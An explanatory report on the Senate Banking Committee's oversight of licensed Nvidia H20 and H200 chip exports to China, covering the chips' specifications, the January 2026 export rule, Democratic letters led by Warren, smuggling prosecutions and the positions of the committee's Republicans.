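# Senate Banking Committee members on Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales to China

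## The chips, the export licenses and the committee's role

In 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its H20 and H200 chips to China in return for a share of the money. Nvidia had made the H20 for the Chinese market, while the H200 was a much stronger chip made for sale elsewhere. These exports need a license from the Commerce Department, and the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (the Banking Committee) oversees the law governing those licenses. The committee's Democrats, led by Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, opposed the sales in a series of letters. Its Republicans took a range of positions, and in December 2026 they joined in authorizing a subpoena for a member of Trump's cabinet.

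### What the two chips can do

An AI chip performs many simple calculations at once. Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. Training builds a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Running the model, which engineers call inference, produces answers for users. Training depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory, because the chip has to fetch the weights again for each new piece of text.

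US export rules rate chips by a score called total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. By the usual published specifications, the H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 2,368. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion, which gives 15,832.

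| | H20 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | 6.7 |
| Score under US rules | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | about 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.2 |

The H200's figures fall within the ranges the government set for a tariff that Trump imposed in January 2026 to collect money on these sales. The tariff covers chips scoring between 14,000 and 17,500 with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). It has no such range for the H20, so that chip's score is based on its specifications alone.

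The gap in calculating speed matters a lot for training. If that speed is the only limit, a job that takes 1,000 H200s 30 days would take 1,000 H20s about 200 days. The difference in performance can be small when running models. If a model has 70 gigabytes of weights and serves one user at a time, an H200 can read through the weights about 69 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, with each pass producing one fragment of text. Trump's description of the H20 as "obsolete" was fair enough for training but much less so for running models.

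Neither the H20 nor the H200 is Nvidia's most powerful chip. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), the law firm ArentFox Schiff described the H200 as the company's second most powerful processor. The Blackwell generation was already more powerful then, and by November 2026 Nvidia was shipping a newer system, Vera Rubin.

### From the H20 halt to the H200 rule

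The US government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the limits. Nvidia cut the H20's computing power to stay within them. In April 2025 the administration, citing national security, began requiring a license to export the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia estimated that this would cost it $5.5 billion.

The halt lasted about three months. In July Nvidia and its competitor AMD disclosed that Washington would let them resume sales of the H20 and of AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets. On August 11 Trump confirmed that the two companies would hand over 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in exchange for the licenses. The Associated Press (2025) reported in *‘We negotiated a little deal’* that Trump had first wanted 20 percent.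 Trump credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with bargaining it down. Nvidia said at the time that it had not shipped an H20 to China for months.

Trump announced the larger decision on December 8, 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and the government's share would be 25 percent. The same terms would apply to AMD, Intel and other American makers of similar chips.

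The announcement required a rule change from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules and decides on licenses. BIS had been reviewing H200 applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse unless it had a strong reason to approve. On January 13, 2026, it issued a rule replacing that presumption with case-by-case review, in which it judges each application on stated conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Trump signed the proclamation imposing the 25 percent import tariff on January 14, and both measures took effect the next day.

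### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

The new policy covers chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls well inside both limits, while AMD's MI325X only just fits under the limit on the score. To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

- Volume: the total computing performance it sends to China and Macau must stay under half of what it ships to US customers for use in the United States. Counted in H200s alone, that is one chip for China for every two at home.
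- Supply: it must certify, with supporting data, that US orders will not face delays and that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from chips for US users.
- Testing: an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment before it leaves the country.
- Buyers and users: it must confirm that the chips will not go to military, military-intelligence or weapons users, and give BIS the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

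If the buyer rents out computing power over the internet, the exporter also has to verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone BIS does not know about.

ArentFox Schiff pointed out that the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, pay the tariff and have them tested before sending them to China. A request to ship them directly from another country still faces a presumption of denial.

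The list is demanding as written, but its effect depends on how well the government can check it. Most of it consists of statements by the exporter, some of which repeat what a Chinese buyer has told it. Mayer Brown noted that when the rule came out, Congress was about to give BIS at least $10 million to enforce its chip restrictions. That is small compared with the trade, which reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter later that year.

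### Licenses granted and chips shipped

Approvals came well before deliveries. Nvidia disclosed the first license on February 25, 2026. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but none had received any chips. On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun, but that there had been "minimal exports" so far. In its coverage of the hearing, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had just received approval to buy Nvidia and AMD chips.

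As of July, the policy appeared to have had little practical effect. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave that figure on a November 17 call, where she also said the company was "no longer shipping" those products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

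Licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter. The chips mattered more to the buyers. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. By the score used in the US rules, 10,000 H200s are equivalent to nearly 67,000 H20s.

Beijing also held the numbers down by restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities would not let them in on a large scale. That count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia booked most of that stock in another period, the chips reached Hong Kong by another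 route, or the count is too high. The answer matters for enforcement because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

By then the administration was tightening a different set of controls. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. It also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from renting access abroad to chips they are not allowed to buy, and to limit diversion, the movement of controlled chips to forbidden users through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues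 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

### Why a banking committee has a say

The Senate's standing rules give the Banking Committee responsibility for export controls, along with banks, housing and monetary policy. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, which is why Kessler testified there. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Trump signed on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense bill. It is the legal basis for most of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does. According to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the powers under the act include regulating exports, re-exports and transfers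 within a foreign country, and restricting sales to foreign persons whom the government considers a threat.

ECRA also lets BIS change its rules without asking for public comment, so the executive branch can reverse its policy on a chip quickly, as it did twice with the H20 in 2025. Congress has no vote on individual licenses. In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI Overwatch Act, which would require 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS could license advanced chips for China, much as the law already does for arms sales. In the Senate, a bill to rewrite ECRA would normally start in the Banking Committee.

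The Senate Banking Committee's letterhead lists 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. Tim Scott of South Carolina is the chairman, and Warren is the ranking member, the senior Democrat. The chairman decides which hearings to hold and which bills get a vote. The minority can write letters, question witnesses at hearings and publish its findings. It cannot subpoena anyone by itself, because Democrats would need two Republicans to join them if all 24 members voted.

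ECRA gives the ranking member one right that does not depend on the chairman. Section 1761(h) requires the government to make export license information, including applications, available to a committee with jurisdiction when either the chairman or the ranking member requests it. Members may not publish confidential material obtained this way unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret is against the national interest. If the department stalls, a ranking member can only use letters and publicity to press it, because compelling it to comply still requires a majority. Kessler said in July 2026 that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

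Huang testified before the committee on December 3, 2026. He had resigned in November but was back in the job by then. Senators asked him about smuggled chips, Nvidia's sales to a Singapore-based company called Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Scott opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" and announced a demand that Nvidia preserve its records, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Warren blamed the government as well as Huang, asking why it had let him do it.

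At the same hearing Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, pushed for a subpoena for Lutnick, who had already put off one appearance. The committee agreed by voice vote with no audible opposition. Lotz and Pantazi (2026) reported in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* that Scott can now issue the subpoena without another vote if Lutnick does not appear on December 17. Getting that date had taken repeated negotiations, threats of a subpoena and help from the White House. Scott and Warren also said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's whole board.

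The law firm Jenner & Block reported in *Democrats Flip the Senate* that Democrats won a Senate majority in the November 2026 elections. Warren is in line to chair the committee in the new Congress, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren Gears Up to Take On Wall Street* (2026). As chair, she would control the hearing schedule and have a majority to support subpoenas.

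## The case against the sales made by Warren and other Democrats

In February 2025 Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, to prohibit exports of the H20 to China. Between April 2025 and June 2026 Warren made the Democratic case in further letters to Lutnick, Trump, Kessler and Nvidia. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Mark Warner of Virginia and Andy Kim of New Jersey, all Democrats on the Banking Committee, each signed two of the letters. The other signers were not on the committee.

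| Date | Sent to | Committee signers | Other signers | Request | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 14, 2025 | Lutnick | Warren | None | Restrict exports of the H20 | No deadline |
| July 28, 2025 | Lutnick | Warren, Reed, Warner | Chuck Schumer, Chris Coons | Reverse the H20 decision | No deadline announced |
| August 15, 2025 | Trump | Warren, Reed, Warner | Schumer, Coons, Jeanne Shaheen | Reverse the deal and explain the 15 percent share | August 22 |
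| December 3, 2025 | Lutnick | Warren, Kim | None | Limit sales of advanced chips to China | No deadline |
| December 12, 2025 | Lutnick | Warren, Kim | Schumer, Ron Wyden, Michael Bennet, Tim Kaine, Elissa Slotkin | Answer 12 questions about the H200 | December 19 |
| December 22, 2025 | Kessler | Warren | Rep. Gregory Meeks | Hand over licensing information | January 12, 2026 |
| June 1, 2026 | Nvidia | Warren | None | Answer four questions about diversion | June 18 |

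### What the chips would do for China

The April letter was mainly about running AI models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had recently released R1, a "reasoning" model. Such models work through a problem at length before answering, so each reply needs more computing. Warren argued that this had raised the value of chips like the H20. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she cited reports that Chinese companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered at least $16 billion worth. That came to more than a million AI chips, far more than China could make for itself. The accompanying press release, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025), included a warning that Beijing could use the chips to strengthen its military and its surveillance of the public.

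Her argument about running models applied well to the H20, which can produce text for a single user almost as fast as the H200. In July she and four other senators told Lutnick that such chips were also critical to China's ability to train large models. That claim is harder to defend because the H20 has only about 15 percent of the H200's computing speed, although a million H20s would still have the computing power of roughly 150,000 H200s.

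The July signers had a better argument when they compared the H20 with what China could build. In *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), they conceded that the H20 and AMD's MI308 fell short of the best American chips but wrote that they "give the PRC capabilities that its domestically-developed chipsets cannot." This is the relevant comparison because a chip that is obsolete in the United States can still be the best one a Chinese company can buy. The senators offered China's eagerness for the chips as proof. Later events only partly support them. Several large Chinese companies bought H200s by the thousand, but Beijing restricted imports of them, so it evidently cared more about dependence on American suppliers than the senators' argument assumed.

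The military claims became more specific over time. In August the senators named hypersonic weapons, communications, surveillance and battlefield decisions as possible uses. On December 3, with the administration now considering the H200, Warren and Kim pointed out in a letter that the H20 was already the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever sold to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They also cited Chinese plans for data centers with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and a Reuters report in which a US official said DeepSeek was aiding China's military. Most of this is evidence that the chips could serve military purposes and that some buyers have military ties, but the senators did not identify a weapon that China had built with H20s.

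Nvidia and the Commerce Department replied to the July letter, as Combs reported in *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*. Nvidia said that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the government could see and control every sale. Commerce said that the Biden administration had let the chip flow freely into China and that Trump's was the first to require a license. Warren had made much the same criticism of Biden in April, when she wrote that his administration "did not finish the job." But in its reply, Commerce did not explain why chips it had stopped on security grounds in April were safe to sell in July. It promised only that officials would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each application.

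### Supply for American buyers

Warren also argued that selling chips to China made American buyers wait longer for theirs. In April she cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said his company could not get enough advanced chips, and reasoned that startups with less money must be worse off. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had a backlog until the end of 2025. For the H20, her argument depended on Nvidia filling Chinese orders with factory capacity it could otherwise have used for American ones. Warren attributed that worry to "industry observers" and gave no figures.

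The supply argument was simpler for the H200, since American customers were buying the same chip. On December 3 Warren and Kim wrote that meeting Chinese demand "would" come at the expense of US startups, universities and national laboratories. By December 12 the wording had changed to "could," and the signers asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done of this.

The January 2026 rule partly addressed the concern by requiring exporters to certify that American orders would not face delays. Warren said on January 14 that the rule would permit no H200 licenses if officials applied it in good faith. Her claims about supply lead to the same conclusion, because no exporter could honestly certify this if American buyers were already waiting for the chips. BIS evidently read the conditions differently, because it approved a first license within about six weeks. Nvidia welcomed the rule.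 It said competing in China would support American jobs and manufacturing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

### Export controls in trade talks

The July letter went to Lutnick on the day American and Chinese officials opened trade talks in Stockholm. The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors* recounts that two weeks earlier he had tied the resumption of H20 sales to the agreement on rare earth magnets. The signers, who included the senior Democrats on the Intelligence, Armed Services and Banking committees, objected both to selling the chip and to using it as part of a trade deal. "We shouldn't be trading away key technological advantages," they wrote, and complained that the administration had not consulted Congress.

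Warren and the other Democrats argued that security controls lose their purpose once they can be traded away. The administration had said in April that Chinese access to these chips was a serious security risk. If so, a trade concession did nothing to reduce it. The argument is weaker if the United States got something back that also served its security, such as rare earth magnets, which go into missiles and fighter jets as well as cars. Even so, if the president may trade controls away, China has a reason to hold back other goods the next time it wants one lifted.

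The senators objected to a second bargain in August, after Trump confirmed the 15 percent share. Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, joined the July signers in writing to him. In *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), they called the payment "a commission on a sale of AI-enabling technology" and questioned whether it was legal. They gave Trump a week to explain who had negotiated it, how the government would collect and spend the money, and whether other companies would get similar terms. No public answer from the White House has been found.

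### The dinner, the ballroom and access to Trump

In her April letter, Warren also suggested that Huang's access to Trump was shaping policy. NPR had reported days earlier that the administration backed off a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, where guests paid $1 million a head. Huang had reportedly promised Trump that Nvidia would build more data centers in the United States. Warren wrote that the administration made its decision "during" the dinner, but according to her own press release, the pause came afterward. The administration still imposed the license requirement that same month.

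Warren, Kim and five other senators broadened the allegation after Trump allowed the H200 sales. On December 12 they wrote of "the appearance of corruption and insider access," citing a backroom meeting, Huang's personal lobbying and a donation to the ballroom Trump was building at the White House. They also asked Lutnick to list every meeting or conversation he or his senior officials had held with Huang.

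Huang had access that few executives enjoy, and Trump eventually gave Nvidia much of what it wanted. This does not prove that the dinner or the donation bought the decision, because Trump had other reasons to agree, including the trade deal on magnets and the government's share of the revenue. The senators were careful about this in December, when they said the public deserved to know "whether and how corporate influence may have shaped" the policy. A record of the meetings and of the advice Trump received would help settle the question, but the administration has not published one.

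Neither Commerce nor Nvidia appears to have replied directly to the allegation. A year later, senators from both parties questioned Huang about his relationship with Trump at the committee's hearing, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Trump had called him twice during Huang's short absence from the company. Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Those contacts show how close the relationship had become by late 2026, but came too late to explain the 2025 decisions.

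### The smuggling case and the December questions

The evidence most awkward for the administration came from its own Justice Department, which announced on December 8, 2025, hours before Trump allowed the H200 sales, that it had broken up a network smuggling H200s and older H100s to China. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company had pleaded guilty in October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of the chips. The scheme received more than $50 million in funding from China.

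Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Prosecutors alleged that people working for Gong replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN," in American warehouses. The shipping papers then described the chips as generic computer parts. Unlike Hsu, neither man had pleaded guilty when the department announced the case.

Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney whose office brought the case, called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and said that whichever country controlled them would control AI technology, and with it the future. Four days later, the seven senators asked Lutnick whether he agreed, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). If he did, he would have to explain why the United States should sell the chips to China, and if he didn't, he would be contradicting the Justice Department, which was sending people to prison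 for selling them there.

Prosecuting smugglers can be consistent with licensing other sales, because a license lets officials choose the buyer and inspect the goods. But Ganjei described the harm as the network getting technology to people "who would use it against American interests," not as the lack of a license. A license prevents that harm only if the government can tell who will end up using the chips.

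The senators also asked how Trump had reached the decision, including whether other departments had reviewed it beforehand and, if so, what the Justice Department's national security officials had advised. They asked how many H200s the administration planned to approve, over what period, and whether Lutnick would approve a license for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was a good test of the policy because it is a commercial AI developer, but a US official had accused it of helping China's military. The senators reminded Lutnick that at his confirmation hearing he had wanted China to "stop using our tools to compete with us."

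There is no known reply from Lutnick to this letter or the one of December 3. The January rule indirectly addressed a few of the questions, for example by limiting export volume and setting conditions on supply. It did not describe the Justice Department's advice.

### What the legal demand produced

On December 22, three days after Lutnick's deadline passed, Warren and Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded license information from the Commerce Department. Each was the ranking member of a committee that oversees export controls, so each had a right to the information under the Export Control Reform Act, whether or not the department wanted to cooperate. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires Commerce to keep license applications and its decisions on them from the public, unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in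 the national interest, but it does not allow the department to withhold them from Congress.

Warren and Meeks asked Kessler for information on the decision to allow H200 exports and for a briefing before he approved any H200 license. According to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), their statutory right to information covered applications, approvals, license conditions and supporting evidence. The provision they invoked sets no deadline, so the January 12 deadline was their own choice. The provision applies to information the government has "obtained," which clearly includes an application from Nvidia but less clearly includes a record of why Trump decided to allow the sales.

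Kessler's department missed the deadline, and BIS issued its new rule the next day. Nvidia disclosed the first license on February 25, and it covered only a small number of H200s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Commerce gave Warren and Meeks information on that approval nearly two months late, by their count.

After seeing the license, Warren and Meeks said they were "more concerned than ever" that the administration was undercutting national security, and they called for legislation. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) dates their response to March 16. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Meeks Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales*, they explained that ECRA barred them from disclosing the details. Only a full committee could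 have lifted the bar, and Democrats were in the minority on both members' committees. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the license justified their alarm, and both had opposed the sales before they read it.

The demand got a reluctant department to release documents, but the approvals outpaced the disclosures. The day after the statement, Huang said Nvidia had licenses for "many customers in China" and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). Within a week, Warren joined Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, in asking Lutnick to pause Nvidia's licenses for China and Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

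### The June letter to Nvidia and Huang's refusal to testify

In June 2026 Warren wrote to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Brooke Seawell, who chaired its board's audit committee, to challenge Huang's claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." She cited the $160 million Texas case, another case involving shipments through Malaysia and Thailand, and a March 2026 indictment over $510 million in servers. The defendants named in the indictment included a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker that Nvidia still listed as a partner.

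Warren argued that a company cannot protect itself legally by failing to look. BIS tells exporters in its guidance that if they go ahead with a sale despite unexplained warning signs, officials may treat them as having known where the goods were going. In the letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she asked whether the audit committee considered diversion a material risk and whether it had examined Nvidia's compliance after the Supermicro indictment. She also asked about any independent review and what records supported the claim of "no evidence."

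Warren's evidence varied in strength. The Texas case had produced guilty pleas, while the Supermicro case was still an allegation. She also cited a claim by Culper Research, a short seller, that China accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in the company's 2026 fiscal year. Short sellers profit when a company's shares fall. Warren used the same evidence to challenge Huang's statement in April that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero." His statement is easier to defend if he meant authorized sales, since Chinese buyers had not yet received any licensed H200s. No reply from Nvidia to the letter has come to light.

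On June 4 Warren (2026) invited Huang to testify at a committee hearing on AI a week later and discuss export controls and Nvidia's business in China. Huang (2026) answered two days later that he was "unable to attend" and offered to host committee members at Nvidia's headquarters in California. He did not mention China or export controls. Warren replied that Huang had found time for a dinner at Mar-a-Lago and a trip to meet Xi. Her staff asked Nvidia for other dates when he could speak in public, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

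Also on June 8, Warren asked Scott to call Lutnick to testify. Commerce had posted a notice on May 31 that it would enforce a license requirement for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China. In her request (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren cited a Bloomberg report that a loophole might have let companies such as Alibaba legally buy Nvidia's best chips outside China. The committee did not authorize a subpoena for Lutnick until December.

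In July, Huang attended a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill bipartisan bills that would restrict the chips. When Huang finally testified in December, he dropped the position she had challenged in June. Mollman and Feldman quote him telling Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

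## The case for the sales and the divided Republican members

Supporters of the sales wanted Chinese AI companies to depend on American chips rather than learn to do without them. In July 2025, Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. He stressed that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Combs reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States should not create demand for chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Nvidia and administration officials also said that resuming sales fit with efforts to hold back China's own chip production, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025).

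Much of the dependence comes from software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA platform, which works directly with the most popular tools for building AI models. Huawei's platform, CANN, is built to work with the company's own tool, MindSpore. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that switching can cause expensive delays, so a company that has moved to Huawei may not want to move back. If so, Nvidia could lose these customers for good under a ban, even if a later president lifted it. ITIF wanted the administration to press China to keep its market open instead of taking a cut of the revenue. This advice proved sensible, because Beijing's import restrictions later held back sales that Washington had already approved.

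On December 3, 2025, five days before Trump allowed the H200 sales, Huang also told reporters that export restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI and that Nvidia could no longer sell weakened chips there. "They won't accept that," he said, according to Brown (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. He said he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first. Huang has often said that revenue from China helps pay for Nvidia's research at home.

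This argument differed from Lutnick's. In July he had defended selling a weak chip, but by December the administration was defending the sale of Nvidia's second most powerful one. The software argument supports selling either, and it sets no obvious limit on which chips to sell, since Blackwell chips would presumably tie Chinese developers to CUDA even more firmly. Trump kept Blackwell chips off the Chinese market, so he evidently accepted that some chips were too useful to sell to China.

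The administration responded to security concerns by saying it would choose the buyers. Trump promised to sell to "approved customers" under conditions that allowed for "continued strong National Security," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Greenlights Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Prompting Security Alarms*. Asked in August about the 15 percent share of H20 revenue, White House spokesman Kush Desai had said the government could both raise "historic revenue" and protect national security, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025).

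Some House Republicans accepted this case. At a hearing in January 2026, they supported the H200 rule as long as BIS vetted buyers properly, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). Bill Huizenga of Michigan said he appreciated the rule, though he had reservations.

### Where the committee's Republicans stood

No Republican on the Banking Committee is known to have argued publicly for the sales in 2025. Three of the committee's 13 Republicans backed bills to limit the sales, and most of the others said little or nothing about the H20 or H200.

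| Member | Position on the licensed sales | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Banks (Indiana) | Opposed | Sponsored the GAIN AI Act; asked for a pause in licenses in March 2026 |
| Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) | Opposed selling the H200 | Sponsored the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025 |
| Dave McCormick (Pennsylvania) | Unconvinced by the case for the H200 | Remarks in December 2025; cosponsored both bills |
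| Katie Britt (Alabama) | Opposed by December 2026 | Questions to Huang; no statement found from 2025 |
| Mike Rounds (South Dakota) | None stated | Said in December 2025 that senators were open to a range of policies |
| John Kennedy (Louisiana) | None stated | Said in December 2025 that he did not trust Huang's advice on the subject |
| Bill Hagerty (Tennessee), Kevin Cramer (North Dakota) | None found | Praised Trump in November 2025 for withholding Blackwell chips |
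| Tim Scott (South Carolina), Thom Tillis (North Carolina) | None found from 2025 | Pursued the smuggling inquiry in 2026 |
| Mike Crapo (Idaho), Cynthia Lummis (Wyoming), Bernie Moreno (Ohio) | None found | |

The silence was most noticeable in August 2025, when Trump confirmed the 15 percent share. Semafor named two Republican critics, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Don Bacon of Nebraska, both House members. Party loyalty probably explains some of the silence. In January 2026, Republicans in Congress were trying to rein in the sales without publicly criticizing Trump, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). But a silent senator may also agree with the policy or not care much about it.

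In November 2025, eight Republican senators pressed Trump by applauding his "foresight and wisdom" in keeping Nvidia's most advanced chips from China, as Nellis reported for Reuters. Four of them, Banks, Ricketts, Cramer and Hagerty, were on the Banking Committee. The senators' letter named Blackwell, which Trump had said he would discuss with Xi. The letter is weak evidence of what Cramer and Hagerty thought about older chips, because someone could support the ban on Blackwell and still accept H200 sales.

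Huang met the committee's Republicans behind closed doors on the day he spoke to reporters. Rounds said they had discussed the H20 and Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia's Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators* (Reilly, 2025). His remarks to reporters were friendly to Huang but did not endorse the sales. He called the meeting "a very healthy discussion to have." Asked whether Nvidia's goals fully matched US national security, he said the company wanted to compete in China again someday but recognized the importance of export controls.

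Kennedy skipped the meeting. He said Huang had "more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost" and wanted more, so Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice. Brown also reported that Democrats, who were shut out, were frustrated, and that Warren wanted Huang to testify in public.

McCormick, a close Trump ally, gave the clearest Republican answer to the argument about dependence. In remarks quoted in Griffing's *‘I’m Concerned’*, he said he had discussed it with Huang several times and still did not "see the case," though he wanted to be convinced. He argued that China would do everything in its power to develop its own chips whatever the United States sold it, so exports were more likely to speed up its progress than slow it. His objection is strong because the case for the sales depends on Chinese companies choosing their own suppliers. If Beijing is going to push them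 toward Huawei anyway, they can use American chips until the Chinese ones are good enough.

### The GAIN AI Act and the SAFE Chips Act

Banks and Warren sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones. It did not directly restrict exports to China, although Banks also favored doing that, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). How much the bill limited sales would have depended on supply and American demand. If Nvidia could make 100,000 of a chip, for example, American demand for 120,000 would leave none for China, while demand for 80,000 would leave 20,000 for export, however powerful the chip.

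The sponsors of the GAIN AI Act tried to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Senate included it in the version it approved in October 2025. When Huang met the committee's Republicans in December, he lobbied against a provision that would have made sales to China harder, The National (2025) reported. Warren later accused him of trying to kill the act. House and Senate negotiators then left it out of the final bill, within days of Trump's decision on the H200.

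Part of the idea survived in the supply condition of the January 2026 rule, but BIS can change that rule without asking Congress.

Ricketts introduced the SAFE Chips Act (S. 3374) in early December 2025 with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who is not on the committee, and McCormick was an original cosponsor. The bill would lock the existing limits into law for 30 months, so Nvidia and AMD would have to compete in China with the H20 and MI308, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*. It would therefore have blocked the H200 regardless of US supply, but not the H20, which Warren and other Democrats had spent much of 2025 trying to stop.

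Neither bill became law in time to affect the H200 licenses issued in 2026. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

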